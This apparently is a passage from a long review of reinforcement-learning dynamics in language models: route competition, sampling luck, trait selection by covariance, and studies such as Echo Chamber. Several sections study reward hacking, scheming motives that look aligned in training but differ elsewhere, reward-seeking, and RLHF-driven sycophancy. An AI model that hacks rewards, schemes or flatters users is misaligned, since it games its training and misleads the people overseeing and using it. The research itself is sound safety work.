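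Once failures are rare, the contest is almost entirely between the two routes. Let p be the probability of the better route and d the difference in reward. If there are no failures at all, the better route's advantage is (1 − p)d and the worse route's is −pd. Multiplying each by its route's probability gives logit speeds of p(1 − p)d and −p(1 − p)d. The log-odds, which are the difference between the two logits, therefore move at

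2 · d · p(1 − p)

When the routes differ in reward by 0.2, the log-odds change at a rate of 0.1 if both routes are equally likely, but at only 0.004 if the better route has a probability of 1%. An early lead that large for the worse route makes the policy shift toward the better one about 25 times more slowly. How long the worse route survives in practice also depends on whether the policy still samples the better one.

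### Luck in the first few groups

The calculations so far use exact averages, but real training relies on sampled rollouts. In the original example, A is twice as likely as B, but B still succeeds first in a third of runs.

GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16 a large advantage, about 3.9. If the success comes from B, the update, averaged over the group, raises B's logit by 3.9/16, or 0.24, times the step size. A's logit doesn't change, because the policy did not sample A and the advantages in a group add up to zero.

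The effect of one such success depends on the step size. At a step size of 1, it cuts A's lead from 2:1 to about 1.6:1. At 2.9, it brings B level. At 0.1, B would need 29 of these lone successes with none from A in between, which is very unlikely when A succeeds twice as often. A single early success can therefore decide the outcome only if the updates are large. With small updates, early luck matters through an imbalance that builds up over many successes.

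Larger batches also reduce the role of luck. If the system collects three successes before it updates the policy, B supplies most of them 26% of the time. With ten successes, the figure is 8%.

### Geodesic's simulations

Geodesic simulated this softmax model with three possible actions. In the first set, two actions earned the same reward and the third earned less. Five runs followed the exact gradient, all starting with the same probability of failure but with the remaining probability split differently between the two good actions. Whichever good action began with the higher probability came to dominate.

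Geodesic then replaced the exact gradient with sampled RLOO updates and started every run with the two good actions equally likely. Under the exact gradient, neither would ever pull ahead. With sampling, the results were path dependent, and different runs ended with very different mixtures of the two actions. The mixtures varied more between runs when batches were smaller, the learning rate was higher and there were fewer steps.

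A second set of simulations compared honest work with reward hacking. Geodesic assumed that a model could solve only 80% of its tasks honestly, while a hack always worked, so honest attempts earned 0.8 on average and the hack earned 1. When the two started out equally likely, training on the exact gradient led the policy to the hack. When the hack started out much less likely, the policy learned honest work first, then shifted sharply towards the hack with longer training, as the concentration result implies.

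Geodesic ran many sampled simulations from each of four starting points, with small batches and large steps. From some starting points, outcomes varied widely depending on which actions the policy sampled in the first few steps. Even from starting points where the exact gradient still favoured honest work when training stopped, some runs found the hack early and learned it. In this model, a low initial probability of hacking therefore reduces the risk of learning the hack but does not eliminate it, and the protection weakens with longer training.

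The third set simulated a model with three patterns of cognition behind its actions. An ineffective pattern usually failed, an aligned pattern usually succeeded both in training and elsewhere, and a misaligned pattern behaved exactly like the aligned one in training but differently elsewhere. Three runs with different initial splits between the aligned and misaligned patterns had identical success curves in training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside it.

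Geodesic notes that this third case is mathematically the same as the first, so the simulation adds no new dynamics. But it shows why measurements of training performance could miss the difference between the aligned and misaligned patterns, which earn the same average reward on the training tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues obtained a similar effect in real language models that they built to be mixtures of this kind.

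The third case requires the two motives to earn exactly the same reward. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive might fit rewarded behaviour slightly less well than an honest one, because a schemer sometimes defects. Probability could then shift to the honest motive even if it starts out rare, but the two-route formula implies that the shift would be slow. When the honest motive has a probability of 1% and earns 0.01 more reward, the log-odds move about 500 times more slowly than they would between two equally likely routes whose rewards differ by 0.2.

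Geodesic presents all of this as an aid to intuition and says the simulations don't prove that language models behave the same way. It lists open questions, including what happens with many more actions, several tasks at once, or other ways of representing the policy.

### Updates that commit too quickly

In the softmax model, an inferior route always loses under the exact gradient. With sampling, however, some algorithms can get stuck on an inferior route permanently after an unlucky start. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), Mei, Dai and colleagues compared three algorithms on a choice among actions with fixed, positive rewards.

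The first method was the plain softmax gradient. The second was the natural policy gradient, which gives larger updates to actions the policy rarely samples, to compensate. The third divided the gradient by its own length. With exact averages, the second and third approach the best action exponentially fast, while the plain gradient's shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/t after t steps.

With one sampled action per step, the ranking reverses. The plain gradient still converges to the best action, but each of the other two methods has some chance of settling permanently on any action, however poor. Mei and colleagues explain this with what they call the committal rate, which is how quickly the probability of all the other actions falls if the algorithm samples the same action at every step.

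When a policy keeps sampling the same action, its chance of sampling a different one falls in proportion to 1/t under the plain gradient, where t is the number of samples so far. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the policy is certain to sample something else eventually. Under the other two algorithms, the chance falls exponentially and its sum over all samples is finite, so the policy may never try anything else again. For example, if two actions begin at 50% each and every sample raises the log-odds of the sampled action by 1, the chance of drawing the worse action forever is about 30%.

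Mei and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of algorithms with no outside information about which action is best, any algorithm that converges faster than 1/t must sometimes converge to the wrong action. They suggest that this helps explain why the results of PPO and related algorithms, which people often interpret as versions of the natural gradient, vary so much across random seeds. They propose running the algorithm several times and keeping the best result. If each run had a 30% chance of failure, five runs would all fail only about 0.2% of the time.

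The result doesn't transfer directly to GRPO or RLOO. In the versions that fail, every reward is positive and the algorithm subtracts no average, so even a poor action becomes more likely each time the policy samples it. In GRPO, a group has no effect if all its rollouts take the same poor route and earn the same reward. But a poor route still gains when it earns more reward than failed rollouts in its group, and it may become so common that the better route almost never appears.

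Earlier proofs for the plain gradient needed small or shrinking steps, and *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity* assumed rewards without noise. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the plain gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, even with noisy rewards. The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, so it doesn't determine which of two equally good routes wins. The result also holds only in the limit of endless training, and a real run may stop while a worse route is still ahead.

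### Models in which the lead doesn't grow

Amplification among equally good routes comes from the extra factor of probability in the speed of each logit. The natural gradient removes that factor. With exact averages, each logit then moves at a speed equal to its route's reward, and the probabilities follow

dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ (rᵢ − R)

The natural gradient follows the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types in a population spread according to their fitness. A and B have the same advantage, so they grow by the same percentage and their ratio stays at 2 to 1. When 99% of attempts succeed, A accounts for 66% of attempts and B for 33%, compared with 97% and 2% under the plain gradient. The ratio holds on average, but the sampled version that Mei and colleagues studied can commit to one action by chance.

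A penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint also protects the ratio. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes the usual goal as the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. The policy that maximises this goal is proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

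where π₀(y) is the starting probability of response y and r(y) is its reward. Equal rewards multiply the probabilities of A and B by the same amount. With λ = 0.1, about 99.9% of attempts succeed at the optimum, and A is still exactly twice as likely as B. This describes the end point, though, and a run with a weak penalty can widen the gap first and close it only slowly. Runs without the penalty have no such pull back towards the original ratio.

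*RL's Razor* gives a reason to expect something similar even without an explicit penalty. It reports that RL on a model's own rollouts tends towards solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. Among policies that succeed 99% of the time, the one with the smallest divergence keeps the 2 to 1 ratio. But its divergence is about 3.4, compared with about 3.7 for the 50 to 1 policy in the table. These values are so close that a general tendency towards small divergences does not rule out a growing lead.

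The softmax model also assumes that each route has its own logit, and its predictions depend on how one divides the routes. Suppose A consists of 20 recursive variants with slightly different structures, each with its own logit and a probability of 0.1%, and B is a single route at 1%. B's logit then moves ten times faster than the logit of any variant of A, so B wins even though A as a whole began twice as likely.

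A language model chooses one token at a time, which changes the result again. Suppose the model first chooses whether to work carefully or guess. If it works carefully, it then writes a recursion two thirds of the time and a loop one third of the time. Careful work always succeeds and guessing always fails. If the two choices have separate parameters, training makes careful work more common but leaves the ratio of recursions to loops at 2 to 1, apart from the effects of chance, because both lead to the same reward. Recursion gains on loops on average only if the model completes recursions successfully more often.

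In a real network, all these choices share parameters, so an update to one response also changes others. Tomihari analyses how far these changes spread by comparing the network's internal features, the lists of numbers from which it computes its next token. Features from different samples often pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

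Tomihari shows that when features overlap in this way, one part of the update from a rewarded response boosts the sampled token more than any other token in every other context. Success with recursion on one problem could therefore make recursion more likely on the next, spreading its lead across tasks. But a recursive function and a loop also share many tokens, such as the function's name and the code that handles small inputs, so rewarding one can make the other more likely too.

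## Traits that spread with success though the reward ignores them

A program that passes its tests also has a length, a layout and a commenting style, and the reasoning behind it has a tone. Plain RLVR scores none of these traits, yet some spread during training because they occur more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones. The same trait can also appear in several routes, so its growth depends on how it is connected to success as well as on which route becomes dominant.

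### Traits that cause success and traits that accompany it

Suppose a model practises writing short functions, and many of the tests include an empty list. Some rollouts check for an empty list first, which makes them pass more often. Some begin with a comment that explains the function. The comment can't affect the tests, but programmers who guard against awkward inputs also tend to write comments, and a model trained on their code learns the two habits together. Some rollouts indent by two spaces and others by four, which doesn't affect the tests and is unrelated to the check.

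Suppose 20% of rollouts contain the check, and 60% of them pass, compared with 20% of the rest. Comments appear in 70% of rollouts with the check and 20% of those without it. Half of rollouts use two-space indentation.

| Trait | Share of rollouts | Pass rate with it | Pass rate without it | Covariance with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an empty list | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.064 |
| Explanatory comment | 30% | 39% | 23% | 0.032 |
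| Two-space indentation | 50% | 28% | 28% | 0 |

Rollouts with a comment do better only because more of them contain the check. A researcher could show this by deleting the comments and rerunning the tests. The results would stay the same, whereas deleting the checks would lower the pass rate. Traits of the reasoning are harder to test because the researcher has to edit the reasoning, let the model continue from the edited version and compare many new answers.

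The RL algorithm gives every token in a passing rollout the same advantage, so it reinforces the comment along with the check.

### How covariance predicts a trait's share

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For a trait that is either present or absent, its covariance with reward is

Cov(trait, reward) = p(1 − p) · s

where p is the share of rollouts with the trait and s is its selective advantage, the average reward of rollouts with the trait minus the average reward of those without it.

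Under the replicator equation, this covariance is also the speed at which the trait's share changes. The probability of each type of rollout grows at a rate equal to that probability times the type's advantage. Adding up these rates for the types with the trait gives p times their average advantage. Because the overall average reward includes rollouts with and without the trait, the average advantage of those with it is (1 − p)s, so the total is p(1 − p)s. In the example, the share of rollouts with comments therefore grows half as fast, in percentage points, as the share with the check, although comments contribute nothing to the reward. Under the plain softmax gradient, the covariance is only a rough guide to this speed, because common types gain disproportionately.

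If the check eventually appears in every rollout, comments will level off at 70%, their share among rollouts with the check. Rollouts with and without comments will then pass equally often, so comments will have zero covariance with reward. Selection will no longer increase their share, but it won't reduce it either. Even a small length penalty would start to reduce it.

The covariance formula is one half of an equation that George Price developed to describe selection of all kinds. The equation splits the change in a trait's average value into selection, which is the covariance between the trait and fitness, and transmission, which is the change in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) uses the equation to study how groups come to manage shared resources. In RL, the closest thing to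 transmission is the effect of an update on responses that the policy did not sample. Since all tasks share parameters, an update on one problem could make comments more common on another where every attempt has failed.

The same work splits the selection term into a covariance between groups and an average covariance within groups. In RL, the rollouts for each prompt form a group. Suppose a model solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and writes comments in 80% of its attempts at easy problems and 20% at hard ones. With equal numbers of each, rollouts with comments pass 74% of the time and rollouts without them 26%. But if comments do not change the pass rate on any problem, GRPO and RLOO do not favour them on average, because both compare rollouts only with others for the same prompt. Pooling all the rollouts would therefore greatly overstate the pressure towards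 comments.

These are averages, and a few early successes can differ greatly from them. Two-space indentation appears in half of all rollouts, so it has a one in eight chance of appearing in all of the first three successes. If the rollouts vary in 100 such irrelevant ways, about 12 traits will appear in all three successes and another 12 in none. The first updates push each of these traits up or down by luck. After 30 successes, the chance that a given trait has appeared in all of them is about one in a billion, and most of the pushes will have cancelled out. Rare success therefore lets irrelevant traits drift more, especially if the first few updates are large.

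### When people's preferences supply the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the checking program with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. RLHF often increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use a covariance to calculate how much a trait changes by the end of training.

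They assume that training maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As in Tomihari's analysis, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(βr(y)). Here β is the strength of the optimisation, equal to 1/λ in the earlier notation. For any trait g, the theorem states that

average of g after − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr), and both the covariance and Z come from the starting model's responses. The proof takes one step. The average of g after training equals the starting average of g · e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting average of g leaves the definition of a covariance, also divided by Z.

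When β is small, the change is close to β times the ordinary covariance between the trait and the reward. Sycophancy then rises if responses that agree with a false belief score higher on average than responses that correct it. The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), so it is small for a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs.

When β is large, a few responses with extreme scores can reverse the result. Suppose that 1% of agreeing responses score 5 and the rest score 0, while every correcting response scores 1. Corrections have the higher average score, 1 compared with 0.05. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, it will agree 48% of the time at β = 1 but 97% of the time at β = 2, because the exponential gives the rare high scores much more weight as β grows. A real run could show this reversal only if it sampled some of the responses that score 5.

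This reversal can't happen when every reward is 0 or 1. The trait then grows whenever rollouts with it succeed more often than rollouts without it, whatever the value of β. As β becomes very large, the trait's final share approaches its share among the starting model's successes. In the coding example, comments would rise from 30% to 41% and the check from 20% to 43%. The check doesn't reach 100% because the ideal policy in the theorem can pick out the successful responses that lack it. A real model usually can't predict which responses will pass without the check, so it gains more from using the check every time.

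Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps across several models, datasets and methods of adding bias to the preferences. Gaps in favour of agreement were common, and the gap predicted which way behaviour moved. They also derived a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from growing while changing the trained policy as little as possible.

They argue that a similar gap under a verifiable reward would point to a badly specified checker, because a good one should distinguish desirable outcomes from undesirable ones. That holds for a trait that makes the answer wrong, such as agreeing with a mistaken calculation. But even a checker that judges every answer correctly can favor comments or reasoning habits that happen to accompany correct answers.

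### Forecasting a trait from the starting checkpoint

If prevalence and selective advantage determine how fast a trait spreads, researchers should be able to predict its spread by measuring both before RL begins. They could sample rollouts from the starting checkpoint and record how common the trait is and how much more reward rollouts with it earn than those without it. They would also need a learning constant, fitted on an earlier run, to convert the selective advantage into a rate of change.

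The replicator equation implies that a trait's log-odds rise in proportion to its selective advantage, so one constant could serve for many traits. Suppose that in one run a trait with an advantage of 0.1 rises from 10% to 25% of rollouts in 100 steps, so its odds triple from 1:9 to 1:3. The odds of a trait with an advantage of 0.2 should then rise ninefold in the same number of steps, which would take it from 1% to about 8% of rollouts.

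A forecast of this kind goes wrong if the selective advantage changes during training. Checking for an empty list gives an advantage of 40 percentage points at the start, but it may give none once the model has learned another way to handle empty lists. A forecast that assumes a constant advantage would then predict too many checks. The method also cannot forecast a trait that no rollout shows at the starting checkpoint.

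Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several RL pipelines and models. They want to replace the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread with measurements, and they hope that developers can address the cause of misaligned traits by identifying the pressures behind them.

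The remedy for a bad habit that becomes more common during training depends on why it spreads. If the habit helps the model pass a faulty test, developers should repair the test. If it merely accompanies a useful skill, repairing the test won't help, but developers could fine-tune the starting checkpoint on examples that show the skill without the habit. If it spreads from other tasks through shared parameters, the cause lies in those tasks.

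### Models built from competing policies

In addition to their proof about growing leads, Barzdukas and colleagues built language models in which they could watch an unrewarded trait spread. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, to answer multiple-choice science questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Every question began with a label, A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels, and each response began with the character's name.

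The fine-tuning data consisted of 1,500 responses, half from each character. Afterwards the model chose each name about half the time. The researchers then trained it with RL on 480 questions, all labelled A, and rewarded only correct answers. Across five random seeds, the share of responses given as Alice rose to almost 100%. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on label A and fell from 0.40 to zero on label B. The original Gemma model had scored 0.65, so RL had mostly restored an existing ability on label A while removing its use on label B.

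If Alice went from half of responses to nearly all of them, accuracy on label A should have roughly doubled. Barzdukas and colleagues traced the smaller rise to measuring accuracy from the model's single most likely response, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

The reward did not depend on names, but the name affected success because the model wrote it first and it largely determined whether an answer or a refusal followed. Refusals on label B became universal because they depended on a name that RL had made more common. RL never rewarded those refusals directly, since no training question had that label.

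The result held in larger models, including Gemma 3 27B, and when two real kinds of task, reading comprehension and science questions, replaced the two labels. Accuracy on the task left out of training fell to zero in every run. The pattern was slightly less consistent when the characters differed in the language of their reasoning, English or Chinese, instead of their names. After training on the label that went with Chinese, the model occasionally went back to English on the other label and still answered a few questions correctly.

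A larger experiment had six labels and 20 policies, one for every possible choice of three labels to answer and three to refuse. The researchers trained the model on labels A, D and F. The policy that answered exactly those three became dominant. Accuracy reached about 60% on the trained labels and fell to zero on the others.

This policy probably began with a share of around 5%. It had nine close competitors, which answered two of the three trained labels and so earned about two thirds as much reward. None of the 20 policies answered all six labels. If one had, it would have earned the same reward as the winner, and which of them won would have depended on their starting shares and on chance.

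The last experiment used questions labelled with years. Three policies answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. Their shares of the fine-tuning data were 80%, 15% and 5%. RL on questions labelled 2025 raised the 2025 policy to 81% of responses, and further RL on questions labelled 2026 raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero because no policy in the mixture answered them.

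The first of these rounds also fits the prediction that when two routes are equally good, the more common one extends its lead. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answered questions labelled 2025, so they earned the same reward. The 2025 policy started with three times as much fine-tuning data. After RL it had an 81% share, which left at most 19% for the 2026 policy, so it was at least four times as common.

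Barzdukas and colleagues were concerned with a safety problem. Some researchers have proposed continually training a deployed model on recent tasks to keep it from behaving well only on old ones. The experiment with years shows how a model could do well in each new round of training and still fail on the tasks that come next.

### Why varied tasks may favour general motives

The behavioural selection model extends this reasoning from visible traits to the computations that produce them, called cognitive patterns. For example, one pattern might make a cleaning robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. The model predicts that a pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that describing LLMs this way could serve alignment research better than current vocabulary, because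 these descriptions may correspond more closely to what training changes.

Suppose a coding agent earns reward for every test it passes, and some of the tests are wrong. An agent that tries to write correct code does well, but one that tries to pass all the tests does slightly better. Several different motives could lead to the highest possible reward. The agent might seek reward for its own sake. It might perform well in training so that it can pursue some long-term goal later, which researchers call scheming. Or it might have a collection of narrow habits, each suited to one kind of task. Since all of these can earn the same reward, selection alone doesn't determine which the agent ends up with. The starting checkpoint also matters, and the simplicity of each motive and the speed of the reasoning it requires may matter too.

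A general motive has an advantage over a set of narrow habits when the agent meets an unfamiliar kind of task. The agent has no habit for that task yet, but it may still succeed if it tries to predict what the grader will reward. If so, training on many kinds of task should favour general motives.

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, turns this argument into a toy model. Each rollout either contains reasoning about how to get reward or does not. If p is the share of reward-seeking rollouts, the average reward on a task is

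p · a + (1 − p) · b

where a is the average reward with such reasoning and b is the average reward without it. The essay calls b the local skill, because it comes from habits that work on one task and may not carry over to others. Training can raise p, a and b, so reward-seeking has to spread before the local skill catches up.

On a single task, the model usually learns to succeed without a rare trait before the trait can spread. Suppose the model seeks reward in a share p = 1% of attempts, and succeeds in a = 60% of those and b = 30% of the rest. If training follows the gradient and all three quantities are equally easy to change, the log-odds of p rise at p(1 − p)(a − b), or 0.003. The log-odds of b rise at (1 − p) · b(1 − b), or 0.21, which is 70 times faster. Because the model gets far more practice without reward-seeking than with it, the gap in reward closes long before reward-seeking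 becomes common.

With many tasks, the result depends on what carries over between them. If the tendency to seek reward carries over fully and local skills don't carry over at all, every task strengthens the same tendency, while each local skill has to develop alone. Reward-seeking and the local skills initially grow at the same speed with around 70 tasks, or about 700 if reward-seeking starts at 0.1%. These speeds change during training, so the figures are only a rough guide to which will dominate, but they show why a rarer trait needs more varied training.

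Simulations in *Physics of RL* showed a similar pattern. The essay defines critical diversity as the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking dominates after long training. Critical diversity rose as reward-seeking became rarer at the start, and the relationship was nearly a straight line on log-log axes. The trend held in simulations with up to 10,000 tasks, where tasks differed from one another and habits carried over only between similar ones.

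The result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to other tasks at least as well as local skills do, and neither assumption is certain. The essay also treats reward-seeking and local skills as separate, although a model that reasons about its grader still has to be able to do the task. In the comments, one reader noted that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks, and the author agreed that this was probably true of most abstract reasoning skills developers want. Varied training may therefore favour general skills without favouring a general interest in reward.

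### How often this happens in ordinary training

The mixtures of characters show that an unrewarded trait can take over, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. Barzdukas and colleagues call their models existence proofs and describe the experiments as small and synthetic. In the main experiment, they deliberately tied each refusal to a name, gave the two characters equal shares of the fine-tuning data and marked every prompt with a label. In other versions, they changed the model size, the labels or the names one at a time, but found it hard to change all three together.

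Models of this kind can still test the theory. The covariance formula does not depend on how a trait got into the starting checkpoint, so if it failed in a model where researchers control prevalence and reward, it would be unlikely to work anywhere else. *Physics of RL* recommends building such models for this reason, and argues that existing training runs are too complicated to test each assumption separately. To know how common the effect is, researchers need to measure the prevalence and selective advantage of traits that nobody planted. Shapira and colleagues made a start by measuring reward gaps, although some of those gaps came from bias that the researchers had added.

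For reward-seeking, the evidence from ordinary models is mixed. *Physics of RL* refers to earlier work in which such reasoning appeared without anyone planting it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took checkpoints from different stages of RL and fine-tuned each on invented documents describing the preferences of the model's grader and of another authority, such as users or the law. They then measured how the model's choice of whom to please changed during RL.

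vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. A single negative result can't show that reward-seeking is rare, but it does count against the idea that RLVR reliably produces it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise considers it far from certain that motives of this kind will arise.

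A negative result is also compatible with the selection theory. Reward-seeking can spread only if the model sometimes reasons that way and earns more when it does. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which motivations can be rewarded. Olmo 3 may rarely have reasoned about its grader during training, or such reasoning may not have helped on its tasks. Measuring how often this reasoning occurred in the training rollouts, and how much reward the rollouts containing it earned, would help to separate the two explanations.

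## What reinforcement learning amplifies in language models

Researchers need to know what a model could do before RL to tell whether RL amplified a route or created it. This is difficult with most open models because their developers publish little about the pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models on data they had chosen.

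### One answer format out of three

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. They were trained on general mathematical text and up to three collections of solved problems, each with its own format. Every TinyGSM solution is a short Python function with a fixed name. OpenMathInstruct1 solutions also contain code, but between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are written in ordinary prose. A text search can therefore show which collection a response imitates.

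Zhao and colleagues then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, with eight attempts per problem and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three collections was writing almost nothing but TinyGSM functions before the end of the first pass through the about 7,500 training problems, or within at most 60,000 rollouts. Accuracy rose fastest over the same period, and pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training.

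A KL penalty ten times stronger preserved some of the prose answers. Accuracy on a single attempt ended up about the same, and pass@64 no longer fell. Removing the original weak penalty altogether made little difference. Under GRPO, however, TinyGSM-style answers came to dominate even with the stronger penalty. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because their GRPO code applies the penalty separately from the reward, whereas their PPO code subtracts it from the reward.

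The winner was usually the format with the highest accuracy before RL, but there were exceptions:

| Model | Pretraining collections | Before RL | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 4 copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Tagged code 62%, TinyGSM 28% | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, 8 copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | Tagged code |
| 1 billion | All three | Prose least common, TinyGSM most accurate | Prose |

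In the first row, reinforcement learning amplified the less common format. In the second, it amplified the less accurate one, and the model's overall accuracy dropped as that format took over. In the third, it amplified a format that was neither the most common nor the most accurate.

The simple softmax model can't easily explain the second row. Suppose tagged code was right 30% of the time, TinyGSM was right 40% of the time, and everything else was always wrong. With shares of 62% for tagged code and 28% for TinyGSM, the average reward would be 0.298. Tagged code would have an advantage of only 0.002, compared with 0.102 for TinyGSM, so TinyGSM's logit would rise more than 20 times faster despite its smaller share. Under this model, TinyGSM should have won from both starting points.

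Sampling luck is also an unlikely explanation, because GRPO produced the same winner as PPO from each of the two checkpoints. The checkpoints must have differed in some way that the shares didn't reflect, perhaps in how quickly each format could improve with practice. This is prior dependence, but a forecast based on a trait's starting prevalence and selective advantage would miss it. Improvement with practice may also explain the third row. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose, while the smaller one relied on simpler code.

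An early lead could also disappear. In one GRPO run, prose seemed about to become the dominant format when the model switched to the TinyGSM format. Accuracy dropped during the switch and then recovered.

RL also narrowed the style within a format. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model on TinyGSM alone, RL made the model more likely to copy the question into the function's description, as TinyGSM solutions do, and to leave out other comments. The model also converged on one kind of quotation mark, although the reward depended only on the answer.

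Narrowing was much weaker under expert iteration, which samples many solutions, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them. Zhao and colleagues restarted from the original model in every round, so a format's gains could not compound in the same way. But the method also raised accuracy less. One model reached 60% on GSM8K with PPO and stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

The gains went beyond format. After RL on GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three collections improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. Zhao and colleagues had another language model classify the mistakes that RL had fixed. It classified most as misread questions or faulty deductions, and fewer as arithmetic slips.

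These experiments show how quickly RL can narrow a policy, but they don't test the role of rare successes. In the first row, TinyGSM started behind with a 28% share and then took the lead, but a format that common produces successes from the first batch onwards.

### Patterns of reasoning

Formats are easy to count, but two responses in the same format can solve a problem in different ways. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) studied these differences by treating a response as two steps, in which the model picks a pattern of reasoning and then follows it to produce an answer. For a geometry problem, one pattern might be to check each inequality as it comes up, and another to check them all at the end.

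RL can raise a model's accuracy by making it use its more successful patterns more often. Suppose a model uses two patterns, one that succeeds 80% of the time and another that succeeds 40% of the time. If it uses the better pattern in 30% of its attempts, its accuracy is 52%. If RL raises that share to 90%, accuracy rises to 76%, even if the model gets no better at carrying out either pattern.

Chen and colleagues tested this on an easy version of Countdown, long sums, and variants of difficult competition problems. They sorted responses from before RL into patterns, using a language model to help with all but the long sums, and measured how often each pattern appeared before and after training. To measure a pattern's success rate, they gave the model the beginning of a response that followed the pattern and let it finish.

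On every task, RL shifted the model towards patterns with higher success rates. The success rates of individual patterns sometimes hardly changed, most clearly in Countdown. This agrees with most of the *Echo Chamber* runs, although responses in a given format could also become more accurate in that study.

The method was better suited to detecting whether RL selected existing patterns than whether it produced new ones. A new pattern that emerged during RL would have had no category, because the categories came from responses before RL. A pattern can also keep the same average success rate while the model learns to use it on different problems.

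Some patterns may matter because they help a model keep learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) focuses on four: backtracking after a mistake, verifying intermediate results, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the desired result. In Countdown, a model working backwards from 75 might look for a number divisible by 5. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of this work, further pretraining brought Llama models closer to the performance of Qwen models, and the improvement correlated with the models' reasoning abilities before RL.

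If a model occasionally backtracks and this turns some failing attempts into successes, reinforcement learning favors backtracking on many problems at once. Two models with the same initial accuracy could therefore respond very differently to the same training if only one of them ever backtracks.

### Improvement from random rewards

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that in a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained on random rewards and 29.1 when trained on correct ones. Other versions of the experiment rewarded wrong answers, or any answer in the right format. Although the experiment seemed to show that the reward hardly mattered, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

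If every rollout has the same chance of reward, the reward favors no route, so the plain gradient averages zero. Shao and colleagues attributed Qwen's gains from random rewards to the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far each update can raise or lower a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token that starts at 90% can't reach the upper limit of 108%, so the limit only ever stops downward pushes. Likely tokens therefore gain slightly on balance, even when rewards are random. On this account, Qwen improved because training strengthened its existing habit of reasoning through mathematics in code.

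Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a second explanation, that training on random, format-only or wrong rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

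The third explanation is that stronger models benefit more, whatever their family. Its supporters calculate that the bias from the update limit is too small to matter and report gains in models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that, with random rewards, the limit mainly changes the policy's entropy.

Contamination probably inflated the gain on MATH-500, but it may not explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 checkpoints from different stages of development on synthetic grade-school problems, using either correct or random rewards. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some from mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, also reached high accuracy with random ones. When two checkpoints trained on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, the initially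 more accurate one gained more. This is an unusually clear case of prior dependence, because the rewards contained no information about which answers were right.

A rise in a habit during RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the habit led to more reward, particularly in Qwen models. A comparison run with random rewards can help show how much of the rise depends on the reward.

### The dispute over sharpening and discovery

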